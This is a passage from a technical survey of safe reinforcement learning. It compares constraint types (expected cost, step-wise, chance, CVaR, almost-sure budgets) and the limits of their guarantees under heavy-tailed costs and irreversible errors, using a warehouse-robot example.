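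Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that Lagrangian methods do not bound violations during training. Experiments by Achiam and colleagues show how these violations arise. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower strip. The Lagrangian method roughly met the constraint until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run. The constraint cost then rose faster than the method could raise the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier). Starting with a high weight of 1,000 kept a simpler agent within its limit but could sharply reduce the reward.

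### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every update, and their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), was the first general-purpose method for neural-network policies to have one. CPO collects a batch of experience with the current policy and estimates from it how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated reward, subject to two limits: the estimated cost must not exceed the threshold, and the new policy must stay close to the old one. The second limit defines the trust region, whose size κ is the largest permitted Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

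The estimate can be wrong because the new policy visits different states from the old one, and the batch contains few data on those states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected cost is at most

α + √(2κ) × γ × M / (1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later costs less weight, so a cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. M is the largest change in expected future cost, up or down, that can result from using the new policy to choose the action in a single state and the old policy from then on.

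With γ = 0.99 and B = 1, the discounted cost of a run cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, even if the agent bumps into somebody at every step. CPO's experiments used κ = 0.01, which makes the second term of the formula about 1,400 × M. If the new policy leads to one extra bump in some state, M is 1, and for a threshold of 10 the theorem guarantees an expected cost of at most 1,410, which is 14 times the largest possible cost. With this threshold, once M exceeds 0.064 the guaranteed limit is above the largest possible cost and so rules nothing out. The experiments actually used γ = 0.995, for which the multiplier on M is about 5,600 and the largest possible cost is 200.

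A smaller trust region would tighten the guarantee. Limiting the excess to one unit when M is 1 would require a κ about two million times smaller, and each update would then barely change the policy. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that an update with a full theoretical guarantee would take steps too small to be practical. The cost bound affects the guarantee through M, which can be as large as B/(1 − γ). If the worst step has a cost of 1,000 instead of 1, the second term's maximum is a thousand times higher.

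Tangri and Calliess extended this analysis in 2026 from the expected cost to the probability that the total cost exceeds a limit. Their guarantee still requires bounded costs and has the same factor of 1/(1 − γ)². They point out that neither guarantee accounts for the errors an agent makes when it estimates costs from a finite batch.

The looseness of the formula may explain a disagreement about what CPO achieves. Achiam and colleagues claim that CPO nearly satisfies the constraint at every update, whereas Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the methods that are safe only after learning converges. Their own algorithm, for robots with continuous positions and speeds, keeps the expected cost within the threshold in every episode with high probability. It draws many random models of how the robot might move, all compatible with the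 data so far, and accepts a policy only if it is safe by some margin in every model. With enough draws, at least one model is likely to be close to how the robot actually moves.

This stronger guarantee requires the familiar assumptions that costs lie between 0 and a finite maximum and that some policy is safe by a fixed margin in every model that is plausible at the start. Without a maximum cost, even a small error in the model could cause an arbitrarily large error in the predicted cost. The proof can also require many draws, though Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

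### What benchmarks show

CPO performed much better in its original experiments than the worst-case formula suggests. It came close to satisfying the constraint in all the simulated tasks, and in the simplest ones the cost settled almost exactly at the limit. The Lagrangian method usually ended up within the limit but often exceeded it during training.

Violations still occur during training in recent tests. Tangri and Calliess limited the probability that the total cost exceeds a set amount, and report that only their method reliably met this limit during training in all three test environments. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated tasks, with 500 million training steps per run and a limit of 25 on the total cost per episode. No method was best across all tasks, and learning safe policies from camera images remained largely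 unsolved.

Violations can continue after training ends. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most of the algorithms it compared struggled to find a consistently safe policy because they oscillated around the cost limit. Comparing methods by reward alone can also favour unsafe ones. In the experiments of *CAPSULE* (2026) with a simulated one-legged robot, a Lagrangian method earned high rewards but had the most safety violations of all the methods. The paper attributes the high rewards to the method's disregard of the constraints.

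These tests provide little evidence about rare disasters, partly because of how they define cost. In the tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses from Safety Gymnasium, a widely used benchmark, violations are touching or moving a hazard, leaving a safe region, or going too fast. In *CRAX*, most costs are binary, so a light touch and a crash at full speed can both have a cost of 1. The benchmarks therefore satisfy the assumption of bounded costs by design, and an algorithm's score on them is no evidence of how it would behave if the cost of a single step could be a thousand times larger.

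The number of test episodes also limits how well an evaluation can rule out violations. *CAPSULE* evaluates a policy over 10 episodes after each update, and Tomilin and colleagues evaluate each final policy over 128. If none of the 10 episodes contained a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about one episode in four, at 95 per cent confidence. With 128 episodes and no violations, it could be as high as one in 43.

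### Heavy tails: replacing the bound with an average

Some costs have no natural maximum. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if larger values become rare only slowly. A single extreme value can distort an ordinary average, so researchers have developed robust estimators that limit its influence. One of them, the median of means, might split 90 observations into nine groups, average each group and take the median of the nine averages. An accident with a cost of a million then distorts one group's average but hardly changes the median. Other estimators discard the largest observations or give them less weight. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) cites both Olivier Catoni's 2012 critique of the ordinary average and the many estimators that followed it.

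The best of these estimators need roughly 2σ² × ln(2/δ)/ε² observations, which is the first term of Bernstein's count and doesn't depend on the cost bound. For the accident that costs 1,000 and happens once in a million turns, the variance is 1, and the robot needs about 74,000 turns instead of 320,000.

A limit on the variance replaces the bound, however, and the operator has to know that limit in advance. If the average squared cost is at most 1, a cost of 1,000 or more can occur at most once in a million steps, and a cost of a million or more at most once in a trillion. So the assumption allows accidents of any severity, as long as their frequency falls fast enough as severity rises. The 74,000 turns do not test the assumption, because there is a 93 per cent chance that they include no accident.

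Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes*, apply the idea to agents that act over many steps. They allow losses to be arbitrarily large, even with infinite variance, and assume only that the average of |loss|ᵏ is at most σᵏ for some k with 1 < k ≤ 2. Their algorithms take k and σ as inputs. The algorithms leave losses that are too large out of their estimates and add a correction for the resulting bias.

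The drawback is slower learning. In the worst case, regret over T episodes grows like T^(1/k). With k = 2 this is the usual √T, and reducing average regret tenfold takes 100 times as many episodes. With k = 1.5 it takes 1,000 times as many, and with k = 1.1 it takes 100 billion times as many. The regret bound of Chen and colleagues matches the known lower bound in its dependence on T and σ, so a better algorithm would not remove this slowdown.

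Their agent minimises a total loss and has no safety constraint. Nobody seems to have published a comparable theorem for CMDPs. Among recent constrained methods, Tangri and Calliess come closest. They formulate their constraint with Cantelli's inequality, which requires only a finite mean and variance, but their guarantee during training still assumes bounded costs.

A limit on σ could in principle also replace B in the mixing rule. The expected cost of a step is never more than σ, so the ceiling on an untested candidate would be L × σ instead of L × B. With σ = 1, the robot could run its first candidate in one episode out of 19, just as it could with B = 1, even though a single step might cost a million. Liaw and Plaut make the same point about heavy-tailed bandits, where an agent can still explore without regard to risk as long as the expected reward of every action is bounded. But the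 operator would need to know the limit on σ for every action in every state, including those the robot has never tried, and the argument fails if the expected cost of some action is infinite.

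## What does "zero violation" guarantee about a single episode?

Zero violation limits only the expected cost of the policy used in each episode. This is an average over all the ways the episode could go, so a policy can meet the constraint and still produce some episodes whose cost is far above the limit.

### Two policies with the same expected cost

Suppose the warehouse robot can choose between two policies. Under the bumping policy, it takes a crowded shortcut and lightly touches somebody ten times in every episode. Under the pinning policy, it usually touches nobody, but in one episode out of ten it pins somebody against a wall and keeps pushing for all 100 steps. Each step with contact has a cost of 1. The bumping policy has a total cost of 10 in every episode, while the pinning policy has a total cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the other one.

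Both policies have an expected cost of exactly 10, so an algorithm with zero violation may use either of them in any number of episodes. If the pinning policy delivers more parcels, the algorithm will learn to prefer it. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects to the usual constraint because it treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones.

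The constraint does imply something about a single episode. Costs are never negative, so Markov's inequality applies:

probability that the total cost is at least c ≤ C(π) / c

With a threshold of 10, an episode can have a total cost of 20 or more with probability up to one half, and a total cost of 100 with probability up to one tenth. The pinning policy reaches the second limit, so the constraint alone cannot guarantee anything stronger.

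When an algorithm chooses between policies at random, the guarantee also averages over that choice. In the first episode, S-OPS runs an untested candidate with probability 1/19 and the fallback otherwise. The theorem by Stradi and colleagues counts this random mixture as one policy, whose expected cost is at most 10 before the choice is made. Once it is made, the expected cost is 5 under the fallback but can be as high as 100 under the candidate.

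The probability of running a candidate never falls below 1/19, so there is at least a 64 per cent chance that the robot runs one in its first 19 episodes. The expected cost in that episode may be ten times the threshold and still not be a violation under the theorem. If the constraint applied after the toss, S-OPS could not run a candidate until it had evidence that the candidate was safe, and much of that evidence comes from running it. OptPess-LP relies on the same kind of average when it takes an unfamiliar turn with a small probability.

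### Cancellation within a single policy

Stradi and colleagues use positive violation, which stops cautious episodes from offsetting reckless ones, but the possible outcomes of one policy can still offset each other. The pinning policy has a positive violation of 0 because its nine harmless outcomes offset the tenth when C(π) is calculated. Their objection that avoiding one collision does not repair another applies here too, because nine episodes without an injury do not undo the injury in the tenth.

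Taking the excess of each episode's actual total cost would end this cancellation. Over ten typical episodes, it would come to 0 for the bumping policy and 90 for the pinning policy. Researchers have proposed several constraints that look beyond the expected total, and they disagree about the two policies:

| Constraint | Bumping policy | Pinning policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost at most 10 | 10: meets it | 10: meets it |
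| No step with a cost above 0.3 | Breaks it in every episode | Breaks it in one episode out of ten |
| Probability of any contact at most 10 per cent | 100 per cent: breaks it | 10 per cent: meets it |
| Average of the worst tenth of episodes at most 10 | 10: meets it | 100: breaks it |
| Total cost never above 10 | Meets it | Breaks it |

### Limits on every step

A step-wise constraint limits the cost of each step, so a safe step cannot offset an unsafe one. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, every state s has a cost c(s) between 0 and 1, and a state is unsafe if its cost is above a limit τ. The total violation is the sum of max(0, c(s) − τ) over all steps of all episodes. A policy is permissible only if it has no chance of reaching an unsafe state.

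The agent must also avoid states that are harmless in themselves but leave no safe way out. If the robot enters a narrow aisle at full speed while somebody is standing in it, it has not touched anyone yet but may have no action that rules out contact. The paper's algorithm, SUCBVI, finds such states by working backwards from the end of the episode. It starts with the set of unsafe states and, for each earlier step, adds every state in which every available action could lead into the set. An action is safe if it cannot lead into the set.

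This works only if the starting state lies outside the set, meaning that some policy avoids all unsafe states with certainty. That assumption is demanding in a warehouse. If a worker might step out from behind any shelf, however rarely, the only permissible policy may be to stay in the bay.

The agent also has to discover which transitions are possible. SUCBVI accounts only for transitions it has already observed, so it treats an action with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash as safe until the crash has happened.

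If every unsafe state exceeds τ by at least some gap, the paper's limit on the total step-wise violation is of order

S/gap + S²AL²

with logarithms left out. The first term covers states that are hard to recognise. A state just above the limit takes about 1/gap² visits to identify, and each visit adds a violation of about the gap. The second term matches a simple count of surprises. With 10 states, 2 actions and 100 steps, there are 10 × 2 × 10 × 100 = 20,000 possible transitions, and the robot might discover each of them at the price of one ruined episode. At a cost of up to 100 per episode, this adds up to 2 million. If a step could cost B instead of 1, the price of each discovery would be B times higher.

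SUCBVI can need many visits to rule out even a plainly dangerous state. It subtracts an allowance for noise from its estimate of a state's cost, and treats the state as safe while the result is below τ. Suppose the operator plans a million episodes with δ = 0.01 and τ = 0.3. The paper's formula then requires about 85 visits to rule out a state in which the robot hits somebody every time, at a cost of 1. With exact cost readings, one visit would be enough, but even one collision may be unacceptable.

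*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) shows that step-wise constraints can also make learning easier. Its algorithm, SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration), keeps a list of actions that may still be safe and plans using only those. If the unsafe actions are the ones with unpredictable results, the rewards of safe policies vary less and the agent needs less data to compare them. When the total reward of every safe policy is deterministic, regret grows only like a power of log T instead of √T. In the worst case, both regret and violation still grow like √T. The paper also proves that regret must depend on how hard it is to identify the unsafe actions.

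In this work the limit applies to the mean cost of each decision. Suppose a manoeuvre makes a robot bump into a person one time in 20. Its mean cost is 0.05, which meets a step-wise limit of 0.1, so a robot that repeats it at all 100 steps of an episode causes five bumps on average without a recorded violation. To prevent this, the designer has to make "in contact with a person" a separate state, which SVAE would then avoid. But this again assumes that some policy can avoid the state with certainty.

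SVAE, like SUCBVI, allows violations while the agent explores. Zuo and colleagues mention algorithms that meet step-wise constraints throughout learning with high probability, but these start with known safe actions or policies. Of the other methods of this kind that Zhao and colleagues list, one requires a full model of how the system moves, another requires linear cost functions, and a third needs a default policy that is already safe at every step. That is a much stricter requirement than the one on a CMDP's fallback policy, which only has to be safe on average over an episode.

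### Limits on the probability of a bad episode

A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens. Wachi and colleagues define the version for whole episodes, the joint chance constraint, as

probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any step of the episode ≤ ξ

where the designer chooses ξ. This describes a single episode directly. An operator who sets ξ to 0.001 accepts one bad episode in a thousand, whatever happens in the others.

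The constraint does not depend on a cost bound, because it ignores how bad an unsafe state is. With ξ = 0.1, the operator would, oddly, have to reject the bumping policy in the table, which touches somebody in every episode, but could accept the pinning policy. Defining "unsafe" as a total cost above 10 would make the bumping policy acceptable, but the constraint would still treat a total of 11 like a total of a million. Under either definition, the designer has to decide in advance which events are bad enough to count.

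Chance constraints are also hard to work with. The probability of at least one unsafe step isn't a sum over steps, so the standard methods for expected totals don't apply. According to Wachi and colleagues, most researchers therefore use approximations or extra assumptions, such as known linear dynamics. A common approximation limits the expected number of unsafe steps. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so the approximation is safe, but it is sometimes far too strict. The pinning policy makes contact with probability 0.1 but has 10 expected contact steps, so the approximation overstates its risk a hundredfold.

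### The average of the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the cost of the worst share u of episodes. For u = 10 per cent, the pinning policy has a CVaR of 100, because the worst tenth of its episodes all involve pinning. For u = 20 per cent, its CVaR is 50, because half of the worst fifth are harmless. The bumping policy has a CVaR of 10 for every u. Limiting the CVaR to 10 therefore excludes the pinning policy for any u below 100 per cent.

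Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the formula that algorithms use. In the notation used here, with X for the total cost of an episode, it is

CVaR = smallest value, over all ν, of ν + (expected value of max(0, X − ν)) / u

The number ν acts as a cut-off between ordinary and bad episodes, and the agent can learn it along with the policy.

A limit on the CVaR gives a stronger guarantee about one episode than a limit on the expected cost. If the CVaR is at most 10, the total cost exceeds 10 in at most a share u of episodes. For worse events, the bound from Markov's inequality is multiplied by u. With u = 1 per cent, an accident with a cost of a million can happen at most once in 10 million episodes, compared with once in 100,000 under the same limit on expected cost.

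But the CVaR is still an average, taken over only the worst fraction u of episodes. An accident with cost c and probability f, where f is below u, adds f × c / u to it. This contribution still grows in proportion to c, so if costs have no upper limit, the agent again has no upper bound on the CVaR of a policy it has never tried. The CVaR is also harder to estimate than the average over all episodes, because if u is 1 per cent, only one episode in 100 counts towards it.

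### Limits that must hold with certainty

The strictest constraint on a total requires it to stay within the limit with probability 1, or "almost surely". Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, for which a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough. Their method adds a variable z to the state to track how much of the limit remains. The robot would start each episode with z = 10. After every step, the program subtracts the step's cost from z, so the policy can choose actions based on how much is left. Once z is negative, every further step carries an infinite penalty.

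A policy with a finite expected penalty must therefore keep z at or above zero with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to the budget left at that step. The robot may risk a bump when it has 10 units left, but not when it has none. The constraint always excludes a step with a cost of a million, without needing a bound on costs.

Like SUCBVI, the method requires a policy that avoids the bad outcome with certainty. Sootla and colleagues' equivalence theorem assumes that an optimal policy with a finite total penalty exists. If every policy has even a tiny chance of exceeding the budget, every policy has an infinite expected penalty, and the method cannot distinguish a policy that rarely exceeds the budget from one that often does.

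Computers cannot learn from an infinite penalty, so the actual algorithm uses a finite penalty n, which the robot can again trade off against deliveries. Suppose n is 200 parcels per step and the robot tends to overspend ten steps before the end of the episode. Overspending then loses it 2,000 parcels, so a one-in-2,000 chance of overspending is worth taking for a route that earns more than one extra parcel per episode. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal values converge to those of the infinite penalty as n grows. In their experiments, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test runs with extreme costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced new ones, which they attribute to numerical problems in training.

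The experiments also show that a limit on the average can still allow unsafe runs. In one task, Sootla and colleagues had an agent balance a simulated double pendulum, with costs designed so that safety and performance conflicted. CPO and a Lagrangian method met the constraint on average by prioritizing performance from some starting positions and safety from others. Some of their runs were as unsafe as those of an algorithm with no constraint. The method with the budget had the best overall results. When Sootla and colleagues removed the budget from the state, the agent had no record of how much was left, so it used less of the budget and performed worse.

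On a simpler pendulum task, no test run of the budget method exceeded the limit, and Sootla and colleagues describe the policies as safe with probability 1. They tested each policy on 100 runs and repeated the training five times, but 500 runs without a violation are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a violation rate of 0.6 per cent. On harder tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, a few runs exceeded the limit. A CVaR constraint, tried as an approximation to certainty, failed on a robot-arm task and produced many more extreme runs elsewhere.

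All these results concern the trained policy. Sootla and colleagues state that their method does not address violations during training, so the agent may learn which behavior exceeds the budget by trying it.

### How long unsafe behaviour lasts

None of these constraints depends on the order of unsafe steps. Over ten typical episodes, the bumping policy and the pinning policy each have 100 steps with contact and, with a step-wise limit of 0.3, a total violation of 70. The totals are equal even though the bumping policy makes a hundred separate touches and the pinning policy holds somebody against a wall for a hundred steps.

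Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), that distinguishes the two. For each episode, it divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps by the length of the episode. The bumping policy scores 1/100 if its bumps are separate, and a pinning episode scores 1. The program then averages the highest scores from each batch of episodes. In their experiments, Eckel and colleagues averaged only the worst tenth of the batches, separately for each third of training.

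They tested five algorithms on three tasks from Safety Gymnasium and on a small task called Circle2D, in which an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden region. On the hardest version of Circle2D, 11 per cent of training steps were unsafe for both CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC. But in the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. In its worst batches, WCSAC therefore stayed in the forbidden region for about half an episode at a time, even though it limits the CVaR of the cost instead of the mean.

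On a Safety Gymnasium task, the Lagrangian method SAC-Lag had twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lag, another Lagrangian method, but a much lower EMCC in the last third (0.21 against 0.58). Eckel and colleagues conclude that TRPO-Lag explored more dangerously. Part of the difference may come from how they calculate EMCC, because TRPO-Lag collected 20 episodes per batch on this task and SAC-Lag only one, and the highest of 20 scores tends to be higher than a single score. The comparison of CPO with WCSAC avoids this problem, since CPO had the larger batches and still scored lower.

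A policy can have a low EMCC and still be unsafe. On three versions of Circle2D, TRPO-Lag had the lowest scores late in training because it had learned to drive straight through the forbidden region by the shortest route. The crossing took about nine of the 50 steps, which gives a score of 0.18, but the policy's cost of about 9 was well above the limit of 5. The measure also ignores severity. A fatal collision and a light touch both score 0.01 if they last one step out of 100.

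### Counting only catastrophes

An operator who mainly fears deaths could use Kushwaha and colleagues' cost, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for everything else, and count only catastrophes as failures. A catastrophe ends the episode, so no episode can cost more than 1, and C(π) is the probability of a catastrophe. An algorithm with zero violation therefore keeps that probability at or below α in every episode, including those in which it might run an untested candidate.

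If the cost is 1 for an episode with a death and 0 otherwise, the average cost is the probability of a death in an episode. This answers the objection that the constraint limits only an average, because that probability is what the operator cares about. The operator also doesn't have to weigh deaths against bumps, and only has to choose a threshold α, which must be tiny for a catastrophe. A fleet of 1,000 robots running ten-minute episodes around the clock completes about 53 million episodes a year. At that scale, α = 0.001 would allow about 53,000 deaths a year, while α = 10⁻⁸ would allow about one every two years.

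The safety margin d = α − β is at most 10⁻⁸, because β, the fallback's own probability of catastrophe, cannot be negative. In the first episode, the agent has to assume that an untested candidate is certain to cause a catastrophe, so w is 1. With so small a margin, the mixing rule then lets the candidate run at most once in 100 million episodes, which for one robot means an average wait of 1,900 years.

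The regret bound also loses its content. If rewards are scaled so that the agent can lose at most 1 per episode, a bound of order √T/d limits the average loss per episode to about

1 / (d√T) = 10⁸ / √T

constants aside. This is below 1, and therefore tells the operator something new, only after more than 10¹⁶ episodes. A single robot would need about 190 billion years to complete them, and the fleet 190 million. With the original S-OPS bound of √T/d², the number is 10³². An agent that knows no fallback is no better off, since the Slater margin ρ cannot exceed 10⁻⁸ either, and the guarantee for CV-OPS allows a search phase of order 1/ρ⁴, which is again 10³² episodes.

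The proposal thus moves the severity of an accident from the cost bound to the threshold. Suppose a bump has a cost of 1, a death has a cost of one billion, and the threshold is 10. Dividing all of these by a billion gives a largest cost of 1 and a threshold of 10⁻⁸. The problem is the same, except that light bumps now have a cost close to zero. Keeping the bumps as a second constraint with its own threshold would not speed up learning, because the algorithm still has to stay within the smallest margin.

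One part of the guarantee, its chance of failing, adapts well to rare catastrophes. With δ = 0.01, the guarantee for S-OPS leaves up to a 5 per cent chance that the limit of 10⁻⁸ does not hold. To make that chance small enough, the operator would have to choose a δ of about 10⁻⁹ or less, but this multiplies the data required by a small factor because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

Better statistics could also reduce the figure of 10¹⁶. The allowance for error in S-OPS is of order 1/√N after N visits, so it falls to 10⁻⁸ only after about 10¹⁶ visits. With Bernstein's inequality, about 10⁸ visits without a catastrophe would be enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. But an agent that learns about a policy only by running it cannot go much lower. It needs 300 million episodes without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the policy's probability of catastrophe is below 10⁻⁸.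 The whole fleet would take almost six years to run these episodes even if every robot used the new policy all the time, and a safe agent could not allow that before it had the result.

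## What fails when one error can be arbitrarily costly or cannot be undone?

All the calculations so far assume that the robot continues after an accident. A crash adds to the total cost, but the next episode still begins in the loading bay. Ordinary learning theory, which has no safety constraint, relies even more on these resets, because they let an agent ignore risk altogether.

### Why standard learners try everything

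Suppose the robot only has to find the best of 20 routes. It can drive each route 500 times, compare the averages and then stay with the winner. If the best route delivers 60 parcels per episode and a bad one delivers none, these trials lose at most 20 × 500 × 60 = 600,000 parcels. Spread over ten million episodes, that is 0.06 parcels per episode. However badly the trials go, a long enough run makes up for them. (A longer run needs more trials, to make a wrong choice less likely, but their number can grow much more slowly than the run.)

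Liaw and Plaut find this structure in most algorithms with a formal regret bound. Many of these algorithms rely on optimism under uncertainty, as S-OPS does when it chooses its candidates. If an action turns out badly, the agent has lost a limited amount and learned something. When one loss can exceed everything the agent might gain later, Liaw and Plaut recommend pessimism, which means preferring inaction whenever the evidence is insufficient.

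### Resets and reachability

A bound on the loss is enough to justify trying every action in a one-step problem. In a Markov decision process, an action also changes the state, so it can make later steps worse. According to Liaw and Plaut, theorists therefore usually assume either that the environment resets after each episode or that the agent can reach any state from any other.

The CMDP algorithms described earlier use resets, so a robot that wedges itself between two shelves on its third step loses at most the remaining 97 steps before the next episode starts in the bay. The transition probabilities are also the same in every episode, so in the model an accident in one episode cannot affect the next. In reality, a death in episode 50 might lead the authorities to close the warehouse. The robot would then deliver nothing in the remaining 9,950 of its 10,000 episodes and lose up to 597,000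 parcels, whereas the loss in the model is at most 60 parcels, all from the episode with the accident.

The other assumption suits tasks that run without a break, where T counts steps instead of episodes. The diameter D of such a process is the average number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart, if it takes the fastest route. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a lower bound on regret of order √(DSAT), where S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. If the trip back from the far end of the warehouse took ten times as long, this bound would be about three times higher. If the agent could not get back from some state, D would be infinite.

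In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) call environments where every error can be undone ergodic, and write that in them "there is no such thing as real danger". They consider assuming ergodicity more treacherous than most simplifications. An algorithm designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse than planned when the noise is not normal, but one designed for reversible errors may fail catastrophically when some errors are irreversible.

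Leike and colleagues use a weaker condition, recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy until step t and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the average reward each can expect from step t onwards shrinks to zero as t grows. This average gives less weight to later rewards. Leike and colleagues prove that in a recoverable environment, an agent whose choices become optimal in the long run has sublinear regret, provided the weights meet some mild conditions. Without recoverability, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to T, even though every reward lies between 0 and 1.

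Whether an error is recoverable in this sense depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a bad policy leaves the robot 50 steps from its bay. If the robot looks only 100 steps ahead, the trip back takes half of those steps, however late it happens. If it looks 10,000 steps ahead, the trip takes 0.5 per cent of them. The recoverability condition therefore suits agents that look further ahead as they get older. With a fixed discount factor the condition becomes very strong, because recovery would have to get faster and faster.

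### Unbounded cost and irreversible change

Much of the theory on irreparable errors has no separate cost. It treats harm as a very low reward, and an agent that causes harm then fails to earn a high total. Liaw and Plaut distinguish two versions of this approach. In one, a single step can have an arbitrarily negative reward. In the other, the agent can enter a trap, a state or group of states with poor rewards that it can never leave. An error can have either feature without the other:

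| | The agent can continue as before | The agent cannot get back |
|---|---|---|
| Each step loses at most a fixed amount | The robot drops a parcel | The robot falls down a lift shaft and never delivers again |
| One step can lose any amount | The robot starts a fire next door and drives on unharmed | The robot burns down its own warehouse |

A bound on the loss at each step does not bound the consequences of an action, because an action can lead the agent into a trap it cannot leave. Suppose the agent could earn 1 per step in a run of T steps, but enters a trap at step t and earns 0 from then on. It loses T − t in total. In a run of a million steps, entering the trap on the first step loses the agent 999,999, although no single step loses more than 1.

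In a CMDP, resets limit these consequences. In the first episode, S-OPS assumes that an untested candidate could cost 100, which already allows for a policy that gets stuck in the worst state immediately and stays there until the episode ends. If nobody could reset the robot for a year, one episode would last a year. If the threshold and the fallback's expected cost grew in the same proportion, the probability of running the candidate would still be 1 in 19, but the robot would make that random choice only once a year. Its average wait for the first attempt would rise from about three hours to 19 years.

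Discounting can make a trap look acceptable because it puts a bound on a permanent loss. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1 on every later step adds up to only 99. Suppose the robot can choose between a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps followed by nothing, and a reward of 0.5 per step forever. If we scale discounted value so that 1 per step forever is worth 1, the first option is worth 0.63 and the second 0.5. A robot that knows all this and plans perfectly will pick the first, and by a later step T it will have earned 0.5 × T − 100 less than it would have with the second. Leike and colleagues point out that without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy may have regret that grows in proportion to T.

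### Heaven or Hell

A trap is especially hard to learn about because one visit is enough to lose all future reward. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) gives a minimal example with two possible environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In one environment, choosing 0 on the first step leads to a reward of 1 on every step, and choosing 1 leads to a reward of 0 on every step. In the other environment, the rewards are reversed. Later actions have no effect. An agent that knows its environment earns a total reward of T over T steps. An agent that doesn't know must choose blindly, and either choice earns nothing in one of the two environments.

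Choosing at random helps only a little. If the agent chooses 0 with probability p, it expects to lose (1 − p) × T in one environment and p × T in the other, and one of these is at least T/2. More computing power or a better algorithm would not change this, because the agent has no data when it makes the only choice that matters. With a reset after 100 steps, the agent would try an action, lose at most 100, and choose correctly from then on.

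*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) models the same problem as a Markov decision process called "Heaven or Hell". An unexplored action could lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk trying it. Liaw and Plaut give a version in which one action has an unboundedly high reward and the other an unboundedly low one.

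A safe action lets the agent avoid the danger but not the regret. Suppose the agent can also wait, for a reward of 0.5 per step. If it waits forever, it stays out of Hell but earns 0.5 less per step than an agent that knows the way to Heaven. If it ever stops waiting, it faces the original choice with no new information.

The example is extreme because the two actions look exactly alike. To a warehouse robot's sensors, a lift shaft looks different from an aisle, but an agent can use such a clue only if it has reason to believe that the clue indicates danger. Plaut and colleagues conclude from the problem that every useful guarantee must rest on some further assumption, and they sort the field by that assumption: that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, or that somebody helps it.

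### Two impossibility theorems

Liaw and Plaut study a problem in which one step can do unlimited damage but there are no traps. At each step, the agent sees an input x, a list of numbers describing its situation, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information. Committing means following an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. This asymmetry reflects the view that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an equally large benefit.

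The distance |x| from the most familiar input, the origin, measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Committing has a positive reward at the origin, and its rewards at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between them. (The paper's symbol for this constant is L, but here L is the length of an episode.) Similar situations thus have similar results, but the agent could lose almost any amount in a very unfamiliar one. Regret is the reward lost compared with an agent that makes the right choice at every step.

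The first theorem concerns agents that always commit on the first step. If the inputs come from a distribution whose mean distance from the origin is infinite, then some reward function gives every such agent infinite expected regret. The proof uses a reward that falls as steeply as the assumption allows, 1 − K|x|. Abstaining on the first input x₁ would earn 0, so

expected regret ≥ expected value of 0 − (1 − K|x₁|) = K × (mean distance) − 1 = ∞

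Liaw and Plaut add that the argument also works if the agent commits first with some constant probability, or if it abstains for a fixed number of steps before committing. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is.

The infinite result depends on the mean distance being infinite. If the distance exceeds R with probability 1/R for every R above 1, its mean is infinite. If the probability is 1/R² instead, the mean is 2, and with K = 1 and the reward from the proof, committing on a random input loses 1 on average. More generally, the expected loss from committing on a random input is at most K times the mean distance. A finite mean therefore bounds this loss, which restores the condition under which an agent can explore without regard to risk and still have finite expected regret.

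A finite mean makes disasters rare but does not exclude them. Suppose an agent commits on each of 1,000 steps and can earn at most 1,000 in total. If ruin means losing at least 1,000 on a single step, the probability of ruin is about 63 per cent in the case with the infinite mean and about 0.1 per cent in the case with a mean of 2.

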